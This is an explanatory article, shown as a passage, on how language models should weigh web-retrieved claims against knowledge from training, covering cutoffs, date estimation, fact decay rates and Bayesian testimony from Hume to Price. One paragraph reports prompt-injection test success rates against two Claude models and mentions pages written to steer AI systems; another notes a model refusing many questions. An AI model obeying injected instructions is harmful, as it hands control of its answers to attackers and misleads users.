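# How language models should weigh retrieved claims about the present against what they learned in training

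## What is a knowledge cutoff, and why does it create a problem of evidence?

A knowledge cutoff is the date after which a language model's training data contain little or no information about the world. Language models, the programs behind assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude, get much of their information from text collected before the cutoff, but people use them for months or years afterwards. Developers let models search the web to fill this gap, so models read claims about a period their training did not cover. Some of those claims are true, some are out of date, and some are made up. How much weight a model should give them relative to what it learned in training is a question about evidence, related to the philosophical question of when a person should believe what others report.

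### How a model comes to have a cutoff

Training begins with pretraining. The maker gathers a very large body of text, and software cuts it into tokens, each a word or part of a word. The model is a mathematical function with billions of adjustable numbers, called weights or parameters. Given a stretch of text, it assigns a probability to every token that could come next. The training program then adjusts the weights to give a higher probability to the token that actually came next. After trillions of tokens, the weights hold a great deal of information about the world, because the next word often depends on a fact. For example, a model cannot reliably complete "The capital of Australia is" unless its weights favour "Canberra". Nobody enters these facts one by one, and the weights do not store them in a table with a date for each. A model's parametric knowledge is what it can state from its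 weights alone.

A pretrained model can only continue text. In post-training, its developer trains it further on example conversations, ratings of its answers and tasks that a program can score, until it behaves as an assistant. Anthropic (2026) reports in its Transparency Hub that its Claude models are pretrained on large, varied datasets and then undergo substantial post-training. Post-training can add some newer facts, but it mostly teaches habits, such as declining questions about recent events.

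The maker then releases the model with its weights frozen, and nothing a user types will change them. The maker could in principle keep training the model on new text, but major updates are rare. Pęzik, Kaczyński and colleagues (2025) explain in *LLMLagBench* that continued training of a large model is often impractical and risks catastrophic forgetting, in which new data damage knowledge or abilities the model already had.

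### How wide the gap is

Models released in the autumn of 2026 were already some months out of date when they came out. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.1*, a documentation page for developers, gives that model's cutoff as June 2026 and its release date as September 1, 2026. Anthropic promises not to retire the model before September 2027, so people may still be using it fourteen months after its cutoff. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* gives that model's cutoff as April 30, 2026. OpenAI published the model's system card, the safety report that accompanies a release, about four months later, on September 3. The gap can be wider. Google's *Gemini models* lists a cutoff of January 2025 for a version of Gemini 3 Pro from November 2025.

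A new model does not always have a later cutoff, either. Fable 5.2 has since succeeded Fable 5.1, but Anthropic's *Models overview* lists the same cutoff for it, June 2026. Cheap, fast models tend to stay in service longest. In September 2026, for example, Anthropic's main comparison of models still included Claude Haiku 4.5, whose cutoff was nineteen months earlier.

None of these dates marks a sharp end to a model's knowledge. Anthropic defines its "reliable knowledge cutoff" as "the date through which the model's knowledge is most extensive and reliable", so a model may still have patchy knowledge of later events. For Haiku 4.5 that date is February 2025, but Anthropic's public help page *How up-to-date is Claude's training data?* says the model's training data runs to July 2025. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.8 Flash* (2026) gives a cutoff of March 2026 but warns that in some domains users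 may find the model's knowledge stops at January 2025.

Pęzik and colleagues measured where models' knowledge ends by asking them 1,713 questions drawn from news reports of 2021 to 2025, about seven for each week. They chose questions that nobody could reliably have answered before the event. Another model marked each answer from 0 to 2 against a reference answer, and an algorithm then looked for dates at which the average mark dropped. For Grok-4, a model from the company xAI, the drop came in late 2024, in line with its declared cutoff of November 2024. Claude Sonnet 4, with a declared cutoff of January 2025, had two drops. Its average fell from 1.25 to 0.93 in February 2023 and then to 0.05 in December 2024. The lower marks between those dates may reflect thinner training data, though some of the decline may be due to caution, since the model declined 47% of the questions from that period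 and a refusal earns no marks.

A model may be wrong about its own cutoff when asked. Grok-4 answered November 2023, a year too early. OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B answered September 2021, although OpenAI had declared July 2024 and Pęzik and colleagues found the drop at September 2023. This problem is separate from the difficulty of inferring today's date.

### Text that arrives at the time of use

After its release, a model learns only by reading. The text it can read when it answers is called its context, which can be long in current models. Fable 5.1 can take in a million tokens, roughly 555,000 words by Anthropic's count.

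The context usually includes a system prompt, a block of instructions and facts that the model's maker, or a developer building a product on the model, places before the user's first message. The system prompt can tell the model about events after its cutoff. In June 2026, the US Commerce Department's export controls led Anthropic to suspend two of its models three days after their release, and access returned on July 1. Claude Opus 5 came out later that month with a cutoff of May 2026, so it could not have learned of the suspension in training. On his weblog, the software developer Simon Willison (2026) quotes the notice about these events that Anthropic wrote into Opus 5's system prompt. Anthropic gave the dates, added that Claude knows about the events "only from this notice", and told the model to confirm them and look for newer information when it can search. Models have at times denied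 real events that came after their cutoffs, and the instruction is meant to prevent this.

A system prompt can cover only a few events. For the rest, the model can use a search tool. It writes a query, and a separate program runs the query on a search engine and adds the results, usually titles and extracts, to the context. The model then opens a full page, searches again or answers. Engineers call this retrieval, and a retrieved claim is a statement that the model reads in a search result, web page or document while answering. Retrieval doesn't change the model's weights, so unless the product stores notes, the model has to search for the same information again in the next conversation.

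Search also doesn't help when the model fails to recognise that a question is time-sensitive. Pęzik and colleagues tested Llama 3.1 70B, a Meta model whose training data seem to end in October 2023. They asked it, in effect, whether factory workers with 15 micrograms of lead per decilitre of blood needed intervention. European Union rules of February 2024 had set the limit at that level. The model relied on older, less protective American thresholds and expressed no doubt. Nothing in the prompt contradicted what it had learned in training, so it had no conflicting claims to weigh.

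### Three kinds of conflict

When the model does have something to weigh, the disagreement can lie in different places, and researchers have separate names for them.

A context-memory conflict is a disagreement between a retrieved claim and the parametric knowledge stored in the model's weights. For example, if a company's chief executive steps down after the cutoff, a news page gives the new name, but without that page the model is still more likely to give the old one.

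An inter-context conflict is a disagreement between two or more retrieved claims. For example, a museum's website may list it as closed on Mondays while a travel guide gives Monday opening hours. The model may have learned nothing about the museum's hours in training.

An intra-memory conflict is a contradiction within the knowledge stored in a model's weights. For example, training text from different years puts one footballer at two clubs, and the model names one or the other depending on how the user words the question. In *Understanding the Interplay between LLMs' Utilisation of Parametric and Contextual Knowledge*, a keynote lecture on her group's research, Augenstein (2025) traces such conflicts to training data that represent the same fact in contradictory ways. She expects them where facts change over time or where the answer depends on one's viewpoint.

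Real questions mix the three. If the company changed its chief executive once before the cutoff and once after, the model may have learned two names, and a search may return all three, each on a page that was correct when it was written.

When a retrieved page contradicts what a model learned in training, the contradiction alone doesn't show which of them, if either, is wrong. The world may have changed since the cutoff. The page may be false, or older than the training data. The model may have learned the fact incorrectly, or the page may be about something else with the same name, such as another company.

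### Why a fixed rule must fail

A person whose memory conflicts with a new report can often check the report directly. Someone back from a winter at an Antarctic station who doubts the news can call a friend or walk into the shop that has supposedly closed. A language model has no such access to the world. It has only a memory that ends at a certain date and the text it is given, and searching again to check that text only produces more text. Some of that text deserves more trust (a live price feed is closer to a measuring instrument than a blog post is), but all of it reaches the model as characters in the context.

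Almost anyone can publish on the web. It contains satire, forecasts written as though the events had happened, advertising and mistakes, along with pages written specifically to steer AI systems. Anthropic reports tests of prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material that a model will read. The chance that an attacker succeeded within fifteen attempts was 83.2% against Claude Haiku 4.5 and 7.1% against its successor, Haiku 5.5. That is a large improvement, but resisting injected instructions is somewhat easier than judging claims. A model can learn to ignore all instructions in web pages, because a web page never has the authority to give them, but it can't ignore all claims when it is searching for information.

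A model can reject true news by holding to an outdated memory, or accept false news by giving up a correct memory when a page contradicts it. A simple instruction such as "trust memory" or "trust the page" doesn't prevent both errors, as a small example shows.

Suppose a model learned in training that Anna Berg heads a company, and it then reads a news report that Tom Reyes replaced her last month. The report could be true, or Berg could still be in charge and the report could be a fake with exactly the same wording. The model's memory would be the same in either case, because its training ended before the reported change. A model that always trusts its memory will reject the report even if it is true, and one that always trusts the page will accept it even if it is fake. Any rule that considers only whether the page and memory disagree must give the same verdict in both cases, so it will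 be wrong in one of them.

The same holds over many cases. Let *p* be the share of context-memory conflicts in which the page is right, and assume for simplicity that memory is right in the rest. A model that always trusts memory then errs in a share *p* of conflicts, and one that always trusts the page errs in a share 1 − *p*. If pages are right nine times in ten, trusting memory produces 90 errors in every 100 conflicts and trusting the page produces 10. But *p* varies. It tends to rise as the cutoff recedes and more of the model's memory goes out of date, so always trusting memory gets worse the longer the model is in use. It falls wherever somebody has a reason to deceive, and a model known to trust every page lets anyone who can get a page in front of it control its answers.

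Both rules also apply only when a page conflicts with memory. "Trust the page" doesn't help a model choose between two pages that disagree, and "trust memory" doesn't help when its weights favour two different names.

A model can trust its memory about anything before the cutoff and retrieved pages about anything after it. This is better than either simple rule, but it requires the model to know its cutoff, and the results for Grok-4 and GPT-OSS-120B make that doubtful. It also doesn't protect against false news about recent months, because the model has no memory of that period to check the news against.

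To do better, a model has to use information that tends to differ between true and false reports, such as who published the claim and when, whether independent pages agree, and how often facts of that kind change. In the case of Berg and Reyes, the wording would be the same whether the report was true or false, so the model would have to check the site's address or the company's own list of directors.

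There is evidence that models make both errors. Augenstein notes studies in which models ignore supplied text that conflicts with what they learned in training. In experiments published in 2024, her group gave models passages that contradicted what they had learned, some about facts that never change and some about facts that do. The models accepted the passages more readily when they concerned facts that never change. A careful reader would do nearly the reverse, and would accept a new chief executive more readily than a new birthplace for a dead poet.

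## How does a model know what year it is?

To judge a report about the present, a model needs some idea of today's date. For example, a report that a company has a new chief executive is generally more plausible the longer ago the model's training data ends. Temporal grounding is a model's ability to identify the current date and reason from it. A language model has no clock, so unless the context contains a date, it can only infer one from what it learned in training.

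A model may also have more than one estimate of the date. *Do Language Models Consistently Encode the Current Year?* (van Adrichem, Bhaskar and colleagues, 2026) tested open models in two ways and found two estimates.

### The year in the grammar and the year in the answer

The first test uses verb tense. The researchers gave a model the words "In 1960 there" and recorded the probabilities it assigned to the next word, then did the same for every year in a range. They counted "was" and "were" as past tense and "is", "are" and "will" as present or future. Present and future share a group because a sentence about the future can use "is", as in "In 2025 there is an election scheduled". The associative current year is the first year for which the past forms get less probability than the present and future forms.

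A model's declarative current year is the year it gives when someone asks what year it is. Van Adrichem and colleagues measured this by averaging the answers to ten prompts, such as "As of today, what is the year?"

In 13 base models (models with pretraining but no post-training), the associative year missed the end of the training data by an average of 0.85 years, or about ten months. It was early in eight models, right in four and a year late in one. Adding a month to the prompt reduced the average error only to nine months, and the result for OLMo2-7B was then January 2029, five years too late.

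Factual knowledge gave a much worse estimate than tense did. The researchers asked two OLMo2 models from the Allen Institute for AI for the most recent instance of 18 recurring things, such as the host city of the latest Summer Olympics, and worded each question three ways. The models' training data end in December 2023. The base versions gave the current answer 4% of the time, a real but older answer 81% of the time and an invented one otherwise. A likely reason is that the training data include web pages from 2012, 2016 and 2021 that each describe a different Games as the most recent. Tense is a better guide because years appear with verbs in the training data far more often than any one event appears.

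### Where the two years come from

OLMo2 suits this kind of study because its maker publishes the training data and intermediate versions of the model. Pretraining had two stages, first on a large body of general web text and then on a smaller, higher-quality selection. The associative year of the one-billion-parameter version was 2021 after the first stage and 2023 after the second, and it stayed about the same through post-training. The researchers also counted how often each tense followed the exact phrase "In [year] there" in samples of the training text. In those counts, the tense changed at 2020 in the first stage and 2024 in the second. Both are within a year of the model's associative year at that stage, so the associative year seems to reflect how people write about years.

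The base model had no consistent declarative year. Its answers to the ten prompts averaged 2011, with a standard deviation of 15 years, and it gave its chosen year a probability of only about 6%. Supervised fine-tuning, the first step of post-training, trains the model on example conversations. After this step, the model always answered 2023, with a probability of about 60%.

To find out why, van Adrichem and colleagues fine-tuned the base model again on altered conversations. When they removed every example containing a number of 1000 or more, the model still settled on a single year, but it was 2021. They also tried year-shifted fine-tuning, which adds a fixed amount to every four-digit number in the examples. When they added 200, the model gave the year as 2223. Fine-tuning therefore trains the model to settle on one year, and the dates in the examples largely determine which one.

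### Changing the date

A developer who wants a model to know the date usually writes it in the system prompt, as Meta does for Llama 3. Van Adrichem and colleagues tested this on a small OLMo2 model that they had fine-tuned with a dated system prompt. They gave it the sentence "The current year is" followed by each year from 1900 to 2250. The declarative year matched the prompt in 94.6% of cases, but the associative year matched in only 1.7%. For a similar model without that fine-tuning, the figures were 50.7% and 1.4%, so a model has to learn to use a date it is given.

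The associative year did not match even approximately. It stayed between 2019 and 2030 whatever the prompt said.

The researchers then tried changing the weights in two ways. Year-shifted fine-tuning moved the declarative year to within a year of the target in all eight models they trained. The associative year reached its target in only one of the eight, where the target was 2029, and came within three years in two others. The second method was weight editing, which directly alters selected weights to change one association. Edits aimed at the declarative year worked every time but left the associative year between 2020 and 2023. Edits aimed at the link between years and tenses brought the associative year within six years of every target, but the declarative year stayed at 2022 or 2023.

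The table gives results for five of the eight target years. Each cell lists the declarative year first and the associative year second.

| Target | Date in the prompt | Year-shifted fine-tuning | Edit aimed at declarative year | Edit aimed at associative year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1988 | 1988 / 2022 | 1988 / 2020 | 1988 / 2023 | 2023 / 1988 |
| 2005 | 2005 / 2020 | 2005 / 2020 | 2005 / 2023 | 2023 / 1999 |
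| 2029 | 2029 / 2029 | 2030 / 2029 | 2029 / 2022 | 2023 / 2029 |
| 2058 | 2058 / 2030 | 2058 / 2050 | 2058 / 2022 | 2023 / 2060 |
| 2223 | 2223 / 2023 | 2223 / 2022 | 2223 / 2020 | 2022 / 2223 |

The two years seem to depend on different mechanisms. As a model processes text, each layer computes a long list of numbers for every token. In OLMo2-7B, the researchers found that a single direction in those numbers, at the last token of the year, carries the information about tense. When they copied its value from a prompt about one year into a prompt about another, the verb changed to match the first year. They found no comparable place for the declarative year, and the parts of the model that mattered varied with the wording of the question.

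Using a larger model does not reliably fix the problem. Among nine newer models from the Gemma 3 and Qwen 3.5 families, Qwen3.5-27B did best. It always stated the year in the prompt, and its associative year matched that year in 53.3% of cases. Every other model was below 40% on the associative year. Gemma 3 27B stated the prompted year only 29.6% of the time, compared with 98.6% for the smaller Gemma 3 12B.

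All these models have 27 billion parameters or fewer, and it is unclear how far the results carry over to the leading models of late 2026, which reason at length before they answer. If they do, a model with a June 2026 cutoff could state correctly that it is December and then write that an election in October "will" decide something.

### Official and effective cutoffs

Without a date in the prompt, the natural starting point is the training cutoff, but the official cutoff only roughly describes the training data. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Goel and colleagues, 2025) points out that makers publish this date to tell users when answers become unreliable. It doesn't guarantee that the model has seen nothing later. It may cover only pretraining, while the conversations and ratings used in post-training come from later months.

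Paleka and colleagues give the example of a version of OpenAI's GPT-4o with an official cutoff of October 2023. Asked when President Biden met Xi Jinping in 2023, it answered that there was no public record of a meeting. When the system prompt gave its cutoff as November 2023, it correctly answered November 15. They caution that the press was already discussing a visit in October, so the model may have guessed. Either way, changing the cutoff in the prompt changed the answer, so a model's denial that it knows of an event is weak evidence about what its training data contained.

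A model's training data must predate its release. Paleka and colleagues find that training cutoffs have been moving closer to release dates, so the release date is now a better guide to the cutoff.

A model's knowledge can also end well before its official cutoff date, and the gap varies by subject. Cheng, Marone and colleagues showed this for an earlier generation of models in *Dated Data* (2024). They collected monthly versions of about 5,000 heavily edited Wikipedia articles from April 2016 to April 2023. For each month they measured perplexity, which is low when a model predicts a text well. A model's effective cutoff for a source is the date of the version it predicts best.

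The training data for one of these models, RedPajama, included a complete copy of Wikipedia from March 2023. Its effective cutoff for Wikipedia was nevertheless mid-2019, because older versions of the articles outnumbered the new ones. Cheng and colleagues found that more than 80% of the Wikipedia articles in the data were versions from before 2023. A web crawl collects whatever is online, and a crawl from 2023 contained copies of articles dating back to 2016. The software used to remove duplicates missed copies that differed only in details such as spacing or citation numbers.

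Developers can counteract this. The Pile, a public collection of training text, includes three copies of Wikipedia from March 2020, and models trained on it had effective cutoffs in that month. The effective cutoff was earlier for a version of the data without the extra copies.

News articles did not show the same lag. Cheng and colleagues tested models whose web data ended in 2020 on *New York Times* articles, and perplexity began to rise in early 2020, as the official dates would suggest. A newspaper article normally has one version, so older versions can't outnumber it in the training data. The test left out the later models, which had the largest lag on Wikipedia, so it doesn't show how much the lag can differ between news and Wikipedia within one model. The results suggest that the lag is worst for texts people keep revising, such as encyclopaedia articles and perhaps tax rules.

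In a comparison by van Adrichem and colleagues on 13 base models, the Wikipedia method missed the end of the training data by 2.71 years on average, while the verb tense method missed it by 0.85 years. But if a user wants to know which version of an article the model learned, a Wikipedia cutoff of 2019 may be the right answer even if the training data ends later.

In Pęzik and colleagues' later tests with news questions, many models again lost knowledge in steps. Google's Gemma 3 27B, for example, fell from an average score of 1.11 to 0.88 in February 2023 and to 0.13 in May 2024, three months before its official cutoff. The researchers suggest that such steps may correspond to phases of training. This is doubtful for the first step, because at least eleven models from nine companies had the first of two drops in February 2023, and it would be odd for so many companies to have finished a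 training phase in the same month. It seems more likely that the models shared a source of web text that thinned out around then. Harder questions from that month on would not explain the drop, because Grok-4 and GPT-4o don't show it.

### Are the last months before a cutoff thinly covered?

When a model estimates its training cutoff too early, a common explanation is that people keep writing about events for years. When training ends, the web holds a decade of commentary on 2016 but only a few weeks of commentary on the previous month, so the last months have little effect on the model's weights.

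The errors do run in the predicted direction. Pęzik and colleagues list 23 models with a cutoff declared by the maker. When asked for their cutoff, 17 gave an earlier date and the other six gave the declared date. The training data for OLMo2 also fit the prediction. The most frequent year in the phrase "In [year]" was 2008 in the first stage of pretraining and 2010 in the second, although the data ran to 2023.

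Both findings have other possible causes. OpenAI's two GPT-OSS models answered September 2021, the declared cutoff of the much older GPT-3.5 Turbo. They may be repeating what earlier chatbots wrote about themselves, which is common on the web. The old pages that Cheng and colleagues found in new crawls would make the most frequent year earlier even if nobody wrote anything more about past events.

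A better test is whether a model's knowledge fades as its cutoff approaches. Knowledge of prominent news does not necessarily fade this way. Grok-4's average score stayed at about 1.67 from the start of 2021 until mid-November 2024, then fell away in about six weeks. Gemini 2.0 Flash and GPT-4o each had a single drop, within a month of the declared cutoff. But an average of about ten outlets had covered each story in the test, so these events produced a lot of text immediately. The explanation is more convincing for events like a change of director at a small museum, which may not be mentioned a second time for years.

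Makers' own figures also vary. Anthropic lists a reliable cutoff five months before the end of the training data for Haiku 4.5, but the same month for both for Fable 5.1. Some models do have thin coverage of the last months of their training data, at least on some subjects, but no fixed number of months corrects for it. A model should assume that its training data run somewhat later than they seem to.

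### Estimating the date without a clock

Suppose a model comes out six months after its cutoff and people use it evenly over the following 18 months. A conversation can then take place anywhere from 6 to 24 months after the cutoff, with every moment in between equally likely. The expected gap is the delay before release plus half the period of use:

6 + 18/2 = 15 months.

If the cutoff is the end of June 2026, release comes at the end of December 2026 and use continues until the end of June 2028. Two thirds of conversations take place in 2027, one third in 2028 and none in 2026, so assuming it is still the cutoff year would be wrong every time. The best single guess is 2027 for the year and the end of September 2027 for the date.

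A cutoff early in the year helps only a little. With a cutoff at the end of January, 5 of the 18 months of use fall in the same calendar year, so a model that assumes it is still the cutoff year is right 28% of the time. Averaged over cutoffs at the end of each month, that assumption is right about 7% of the time. A model that takes the cutoff as today's date is off by 15 months on average, while one that adds 15 months to the cutoff is off by 4.5.

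A model can easily mistake the last period covered by its training text for the present, because that text contains nothing from after the cutoff to show that time has passed.

The figures of 6 and 18 months are only illustrative, and real ones can favour the cutoff year more. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5* lists a January 2026 cutoff, a June 9, 2026 release date and a promised service period of at least a year. If use is spread evenly over that year, the midpoint is December 9, 2026, about ten months after the cutoff, and 56% of conversations take place in 2026. For Fable 5.1, released on September 1, the same calculation puts only 33% of conversations in 2026, so 2027 is the better guess.

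A model's use is also rarely spread evenly over time. Many users switch to a new model as soon as it appears, and Fable 5.1 followed Fable 5 after twelve weeks, so conversations are more common soon after a model's release. Other users keep a model for years because they have built a product on it. A sensible estimate of the current date therefore peaks soon after release and has a long tail of later dates.

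Any error in the assumed training cutoff also carries over to the estimate. Grok-4 gave its own cutoff as November 2023. Adding 15 months gives February 2025, before anyone could use Grok-4. Models tend to place their cutoffs too early, so they should shift their guesses later. Refusing to guess would withhold useful information, so when a user asks what year it is, a model should name the most probable year and add that it can't be certain.

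### When the context contains a date

A date in the prompt is usually far better evidence than this arithmetic. In the example, each of the 18 months of use starts with a probability of about 6%. Suppose that dates in system prompts give the right month 99 times in 100, and that the errors are spread evenly over the other months. If the prompt gives the date as March 2028, the probability of March 2028 rises from 6% to 99%. The model should then use that date instead of its earlier estimate of September 2027.

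The same applies when the date lies outside the expected range. The 24-month limit came from an assumption about how long people would use the model, and a prompt dated three years after the cutoff is good evidence that the assumption was wrong. A model that treats its estimate as a hard limit will reject a correct date, as Gemini 3 did in late 2025 when a user told it the year. A system prompt dated before the model's cutoff deserves more suspicion. Its date can't be the current one, so it is probably part of a fiction or a test, or a mistake.

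A developer may also have typed a date by hand and forgotten to update it. Other text in the context can show that the date is out of date. If a reliable page describes something that happened in May 2028, today is no earlier than May 2028, even if the system prompt gives a date in March. The events a page describes are a better guide to the current date than the date printed on it, because sites often update a page and leave the old date in place. Paleka and colleagues found a search result dated January 14, 2024, that mentioned the Nobel Peace Prize for the Japanese group Nihon Hidankyo, which the Nobel committee announced that October.

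## How much should a report count when it cannot be checked?

Once a model has estimated the date, it can judge how far to trust what it learned before its cutoff, and then how much a new report should change that judgement. Both are problems in probability, and writers of the eighteenth and early nineteenth centuries worked out much of the second while arguing about miracles, newspapers and lotteries. The probabilities in the examples are illustrative unless they come from a named study.

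### How old knowledge decays

Every fact a model learned was current at some date, and some of those facts have changed since. The change rate, written λ (the Greek letter lambda), is how often facts of a given kind change. An office that changes hands once in five years on average has a rate of 0.2 changes a year. If changes come at random and at a steady rate, the chance that a fact still holds after a time *t* is

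e^(−λt),

where e is about 2.718. The formula comes from cutting the time into many short steps. In each of *n* steps the chance of a change is λt/n, so the chance of getting through all of them without one is (1 − λt/n)^n, which approaches e^(−λt) as the steps get shorter.

Fifteen months is 1.25 years, so for this office λt is 0.25, and e^(−0.25) is 0.78. Before reading anything new, a model that learned that Anna Berg heads a company should therefore put the chance that someone else now heads it at about 22%. Uncertainty about the date hardly matters at this rate, because the chance of a change averaged over every gap from 6 to 24 months is also about 22%.

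Search engines have a similar problem because they answer from stored copies of web pages. In *Synchronizing a Database to Improve Freshness*, Cho and Garcia-Molina derived the same formula for the chance that a stored copy is still accurate. They gave each page its own rate of change and checked the assumption that changes are random against data from 270 websites over more than four months. A search engine can update its copy by visiting the page again, but nobody updates the weights of a released model this way.

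| Example | Average time between changes | λ per year | Chance the fact still holds after 15 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| A date of birth | Never changes | 0 | 100% |
| A country's currency | 50 years | 0.02 | 98% |
| The head of a company | 5 years | 0.2 | 78% |
| A phone maker's newest model | 1 year | 1 | 29% |
| The price of petrol | 1 month | 12 | About 1 in 3 million |

It is harder to know λ for a given question. In *How often do Answers Change?*, Piryani, Mert and Jatowt (2026) used Llama 3.3 70B to sort 4,031 questions into twelve classes, from answers likely to change within an hour to answers that should never change. Graduate students who classified 240 of the questions agreed with its labels 76% of the time. Six open models then tried to name the class from the question alone. Gemma 3 27B did best, matching the label 52% of the time and coming within one class 79% of the time.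 Even the best model could therefore judge only roughly how fast answers change, and an error of one class can matter. Over 15 months, a fact that changes every three years on average has a 34% chance of having changed, compared with 6% for one that changes every twenty years.

For 1,121 of the questions, how quickly the answer can change depends on circumstances. The leader of the Olympic medal table, for example, can change within hours during the Games but not between them. Piryani and colleagues gave Gemma 3 two different contexts for the same question, each calling for a different class. The model was right a little over 45% of the time in each context, but right in both only 15% of the time. If the two results were independent, it would have been right in both 21% of the time, so it seems often to have kept its answer when the circumstances changed.

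How long a fact has already lasted can also be a clue to its rate of change. Karhade (2026), in *Not All Memories Age the Same*, followed 11,157 pieces of content through the revision histories of 107 Wikipedia articles. No category label ever changed. Entries in the infobox, the panel of key data beside an article, lasted a median of ten years, and opening sentences lasted about six weeks. Editors often reword a sentence when nothing in the world has changed, so the last figure reflects editing more than changes in the facts. In every group where replacements occurred, content that had already lasted a long time was less likely to change in the next period. The simple formula instead assigns old and new facts the same chance of changing.

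Such a pattern can appear even if each fact has a constant rate of change, because the fast-changing ones drop out early. Suppose half the facts of some kind change once a year on average and half once in twenty years. If one of them has already stood for five years, the chance that it belongs to the slow half is above 99%. A long record of stability in the training data is therefore a reason to expect more stability. With fixed terms of office, however, change becomes more likely as the term runs out. If an election fell between the cutoff and the present, the model should base its estimate on that election instead of the average rate.

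Marking all facts down for age at the same rate can be worse than ignoring age. In Karhade's test on an artificial collection of dated facts, a search that used a single rate scored 0.015 on a ranking measure that runs from 0 to 1, while a search that ignored age scored 0.274. Using separate rates for different kinds of fact raised the score to 0.260, still below that of the search that ignored age.

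Only claims about the present go out of date. Iacono (2026), in *The Half-Lives of Generative-AI Evidence*, looked at 40 studies of AI models and found that the newest model in each was a median of 281 days old when the study appeared. One of Iacono's examples, a report that GPT-4o scored 68% in September 2024, stays true, but the claim that "large language models achieve 68%" may be false after the next release. Likewise, "Berg headed the company in June 2026" has a change rate of zero, so a model that can't tell who is in charge now can still state it.

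### How a report changes the odds

The probability that a model gives a claim before reading a report is its prior. Bayes' rule, after the English clergyman Thomas Bayes, gives the probability afterwards. The rule is simplest in terms of odds, the chance that a claim is true divided by the chance that it is false:

odds after the report = odds before the report × likelihood ratio.

The likelihood ratio is how many times more probable the report is if its claim is true than if it is false. If a report of this kind would appear in 50% of cases where the event had happened and in 0.05% of cases where it had not, the ratio is 1,000. A ratio above 1 raises the probability of the claim, a ratio below 1 lowers it, and a ratio of exactly 1 leaves it unchanged. *From Evidence to Belief* (2025), a study that compares language models with this standard, calls evidence with a ratio of 1 irrelevant. In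 its experiments, models that read irrelevant evidence answered with low confidence, although by definition it should have made no difference.

If the prior odds that a large, seemingly sound bank has closed overnight are 1 to 10,000, a report with a likelihood ratio of 1,000 raises them to 1 to 10, or a probability of about 9%. The closure is still improbable, even though the report is strong evidence. A second, independent report with the same ratio raises the odds to 100 to 1, or about 99%. But if the second report is a copy, its ratio is 1 and the probability stays at 9%, because once the first was published, the copy would have appeared whether or not the bank had closed. So a model that stops at the first search result would be right to doubt the closure, and one more search might settle the matter.

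The rule also shows why no prior should be zero. Zero multiplied by any ratio is zero, so a model that gave an event no chance would reject it no matter how many reports it read.

The date comes in through the prior. Let a report of Berg's departure have a likelihood ratio of 50. One day after the cutoff the chance that she has gone is about 0.05%, and the report raises it to just under 3%. Fifteen months after the cutoff the chance is 22%, and the same report raises it to 93%. A model that takes the cutoff for the present will therefore reject news that it ought to believe, even if it judges the source perfectly well. (How sure it should be before stating the news as fact depends on what a mistake would cost.)

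### Hume's maxim and Price's newspaper

In "Of Miracles" (1748), the Scottish philosopher David Hume argued that people trust witnesses only because experience has shown that reports usually match the facts. When someone reports an event unlike anything in our experience, that experience counts against the report, and the stranger the event, the less weight the report deserves. Hume's maxim was that no testimony can establish a miracle unless its falsehood would be even more miraculous. He also thought that an Indian prince who had never seen frost "reasoned justly" when he refused to believe the first accounts of it.

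Richard Price, the minister who had prepared Bayes's essay on probability for publication, replied in the 1760s that by Hume's standard nobody could believe a newspaper, because newspapers mostly report uncommon things. He imagined a newspaper that is right two times in three and carries nine reports of rare events, such as a man killed by lightning or a woman having triplets. Each event is rarer than an error in the newspaper, so a reader who followed Hume would reject all nine reports, even though six are true by assumption. A lottery is the extreme case. The odds against any particular result are enormous, but an ordinary report of the result is enough to convince people.

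In *Hume's Abject Failure*, the philosopher of science John Earman works through the arithmetic of the lottery, following the French mathematician Laplace. The lottery has *N* tickets. A witness names the winning number correctly nine times in ten, and when she is wrong, she is equally likely to name any of the losing numbers. She reports that number 79 won.

- Before the report, the odds for 79 are 1 to N − 1.
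- If 79 won, the chance that she names it is 0.9.
- If another number won, the chance that she names 79 is 0.1/(N − 1), because she has to make a mistake and also happen to land on 79.
- The likelihood ratio is 0.9 divided by 0.1/(N − 1), which is 9(N − 1).
- The odds after the report are 9 to 1, or 90%, whether there are ten tickets or ten million.

The factor N − 1 appears once against the claim and once in its favour, so it cancels. A false report would seldom name the particular number in the claim, so the detail that makes the event improbable also makes the report strong evidence.

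This does not hold for every honest witness, although Price thought it did. In one of his examples, someone draws a black ball from a heap of 99 white balls and one black ball. With only two colours, every mistake about a white ball produces the report "black". If the witness mistakes either colour one time in ten, the likelihood ratio is 9, however large the heap is. The prior odds of black are 1 to 99, so the report raises the probability to only 8%. In Earman's version, with one white ball among 1,000, a report of "white" is right one time in 112.

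Much news combines the two cases. "Berg has gone" is like the ball, because every false report of her departure makes the same claim, so the 22% prior counts in full. "Reyes has replaced her" is more like the lottery. Perhaps a thousand people could have got the job, but a reporter who made an honest mistake would have been unlikely to name Reyes in particular. A model therefore shouldn't trust the report less because nobody could have guessed the name. Nearly all true news from after the cutoff has improbable details, such as election margins, prices or the names of storms.

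Price also held that a strange event is different from past experience, not contrary to it, because experience shows only what happened on other occasions. The Indian prince had learned only what winters are like in warm places. Likewise, a model's training data describe the years before its cutoff, and they contradict a report about later months only to the extent that those months should resemble earlier ones. The training data therefore count against a report that a physical constant has changed, but not necessarily against a report that a cabinet's membership has changed.

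Hume's defenders can answer that Price misread the maxim. Earman reads it as requiring the event to be more probable than not after taking the report into account, which is correct but almost trivial. In terms of odds, the report's likelihood ratio must be larger than the prior odds against the event. Hume then asked the reader to subtract the weaker evidence from the stronger even after that test, and Earman objects that this counts the same evidence twice. A model could make the same mistake by giving a strange event a low prior and then also discounting the report because the event is strange. The second reduction is legitimate only if false reports of strange events are unusually common.

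### Motives to deceive

Price accepted that surprising stories sometimes tempt people to invent them, and he used a lottery to show it. We would believe at once that number 1500 was the first drawn, but we would hesitate if we heard it was number 1, though the two are equally likely. Or suppose that a group of friends has bet on a certain number. They will hardly believe someone who knows about the bet and tells them that their number came up, but they will believe the same report from a stranger who has never heard of the bet.

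A source with a motive to make a claim is more likely to make it falsely. In Laplace's example, a witness who is right about nine times in ten reports which of 1,000 tickets won. If she has an interest in number 79 and names it every time she misreports another number, the chance of a false "79" rises from about 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 10. The likelihood ratio falls from 8,991 to 9, and the probability that 79 won falls from 90% to under 1%. Her overall accuracy hardly changes, so a source's general accuracy is a poor guide to a claim that the source has a reason to make.

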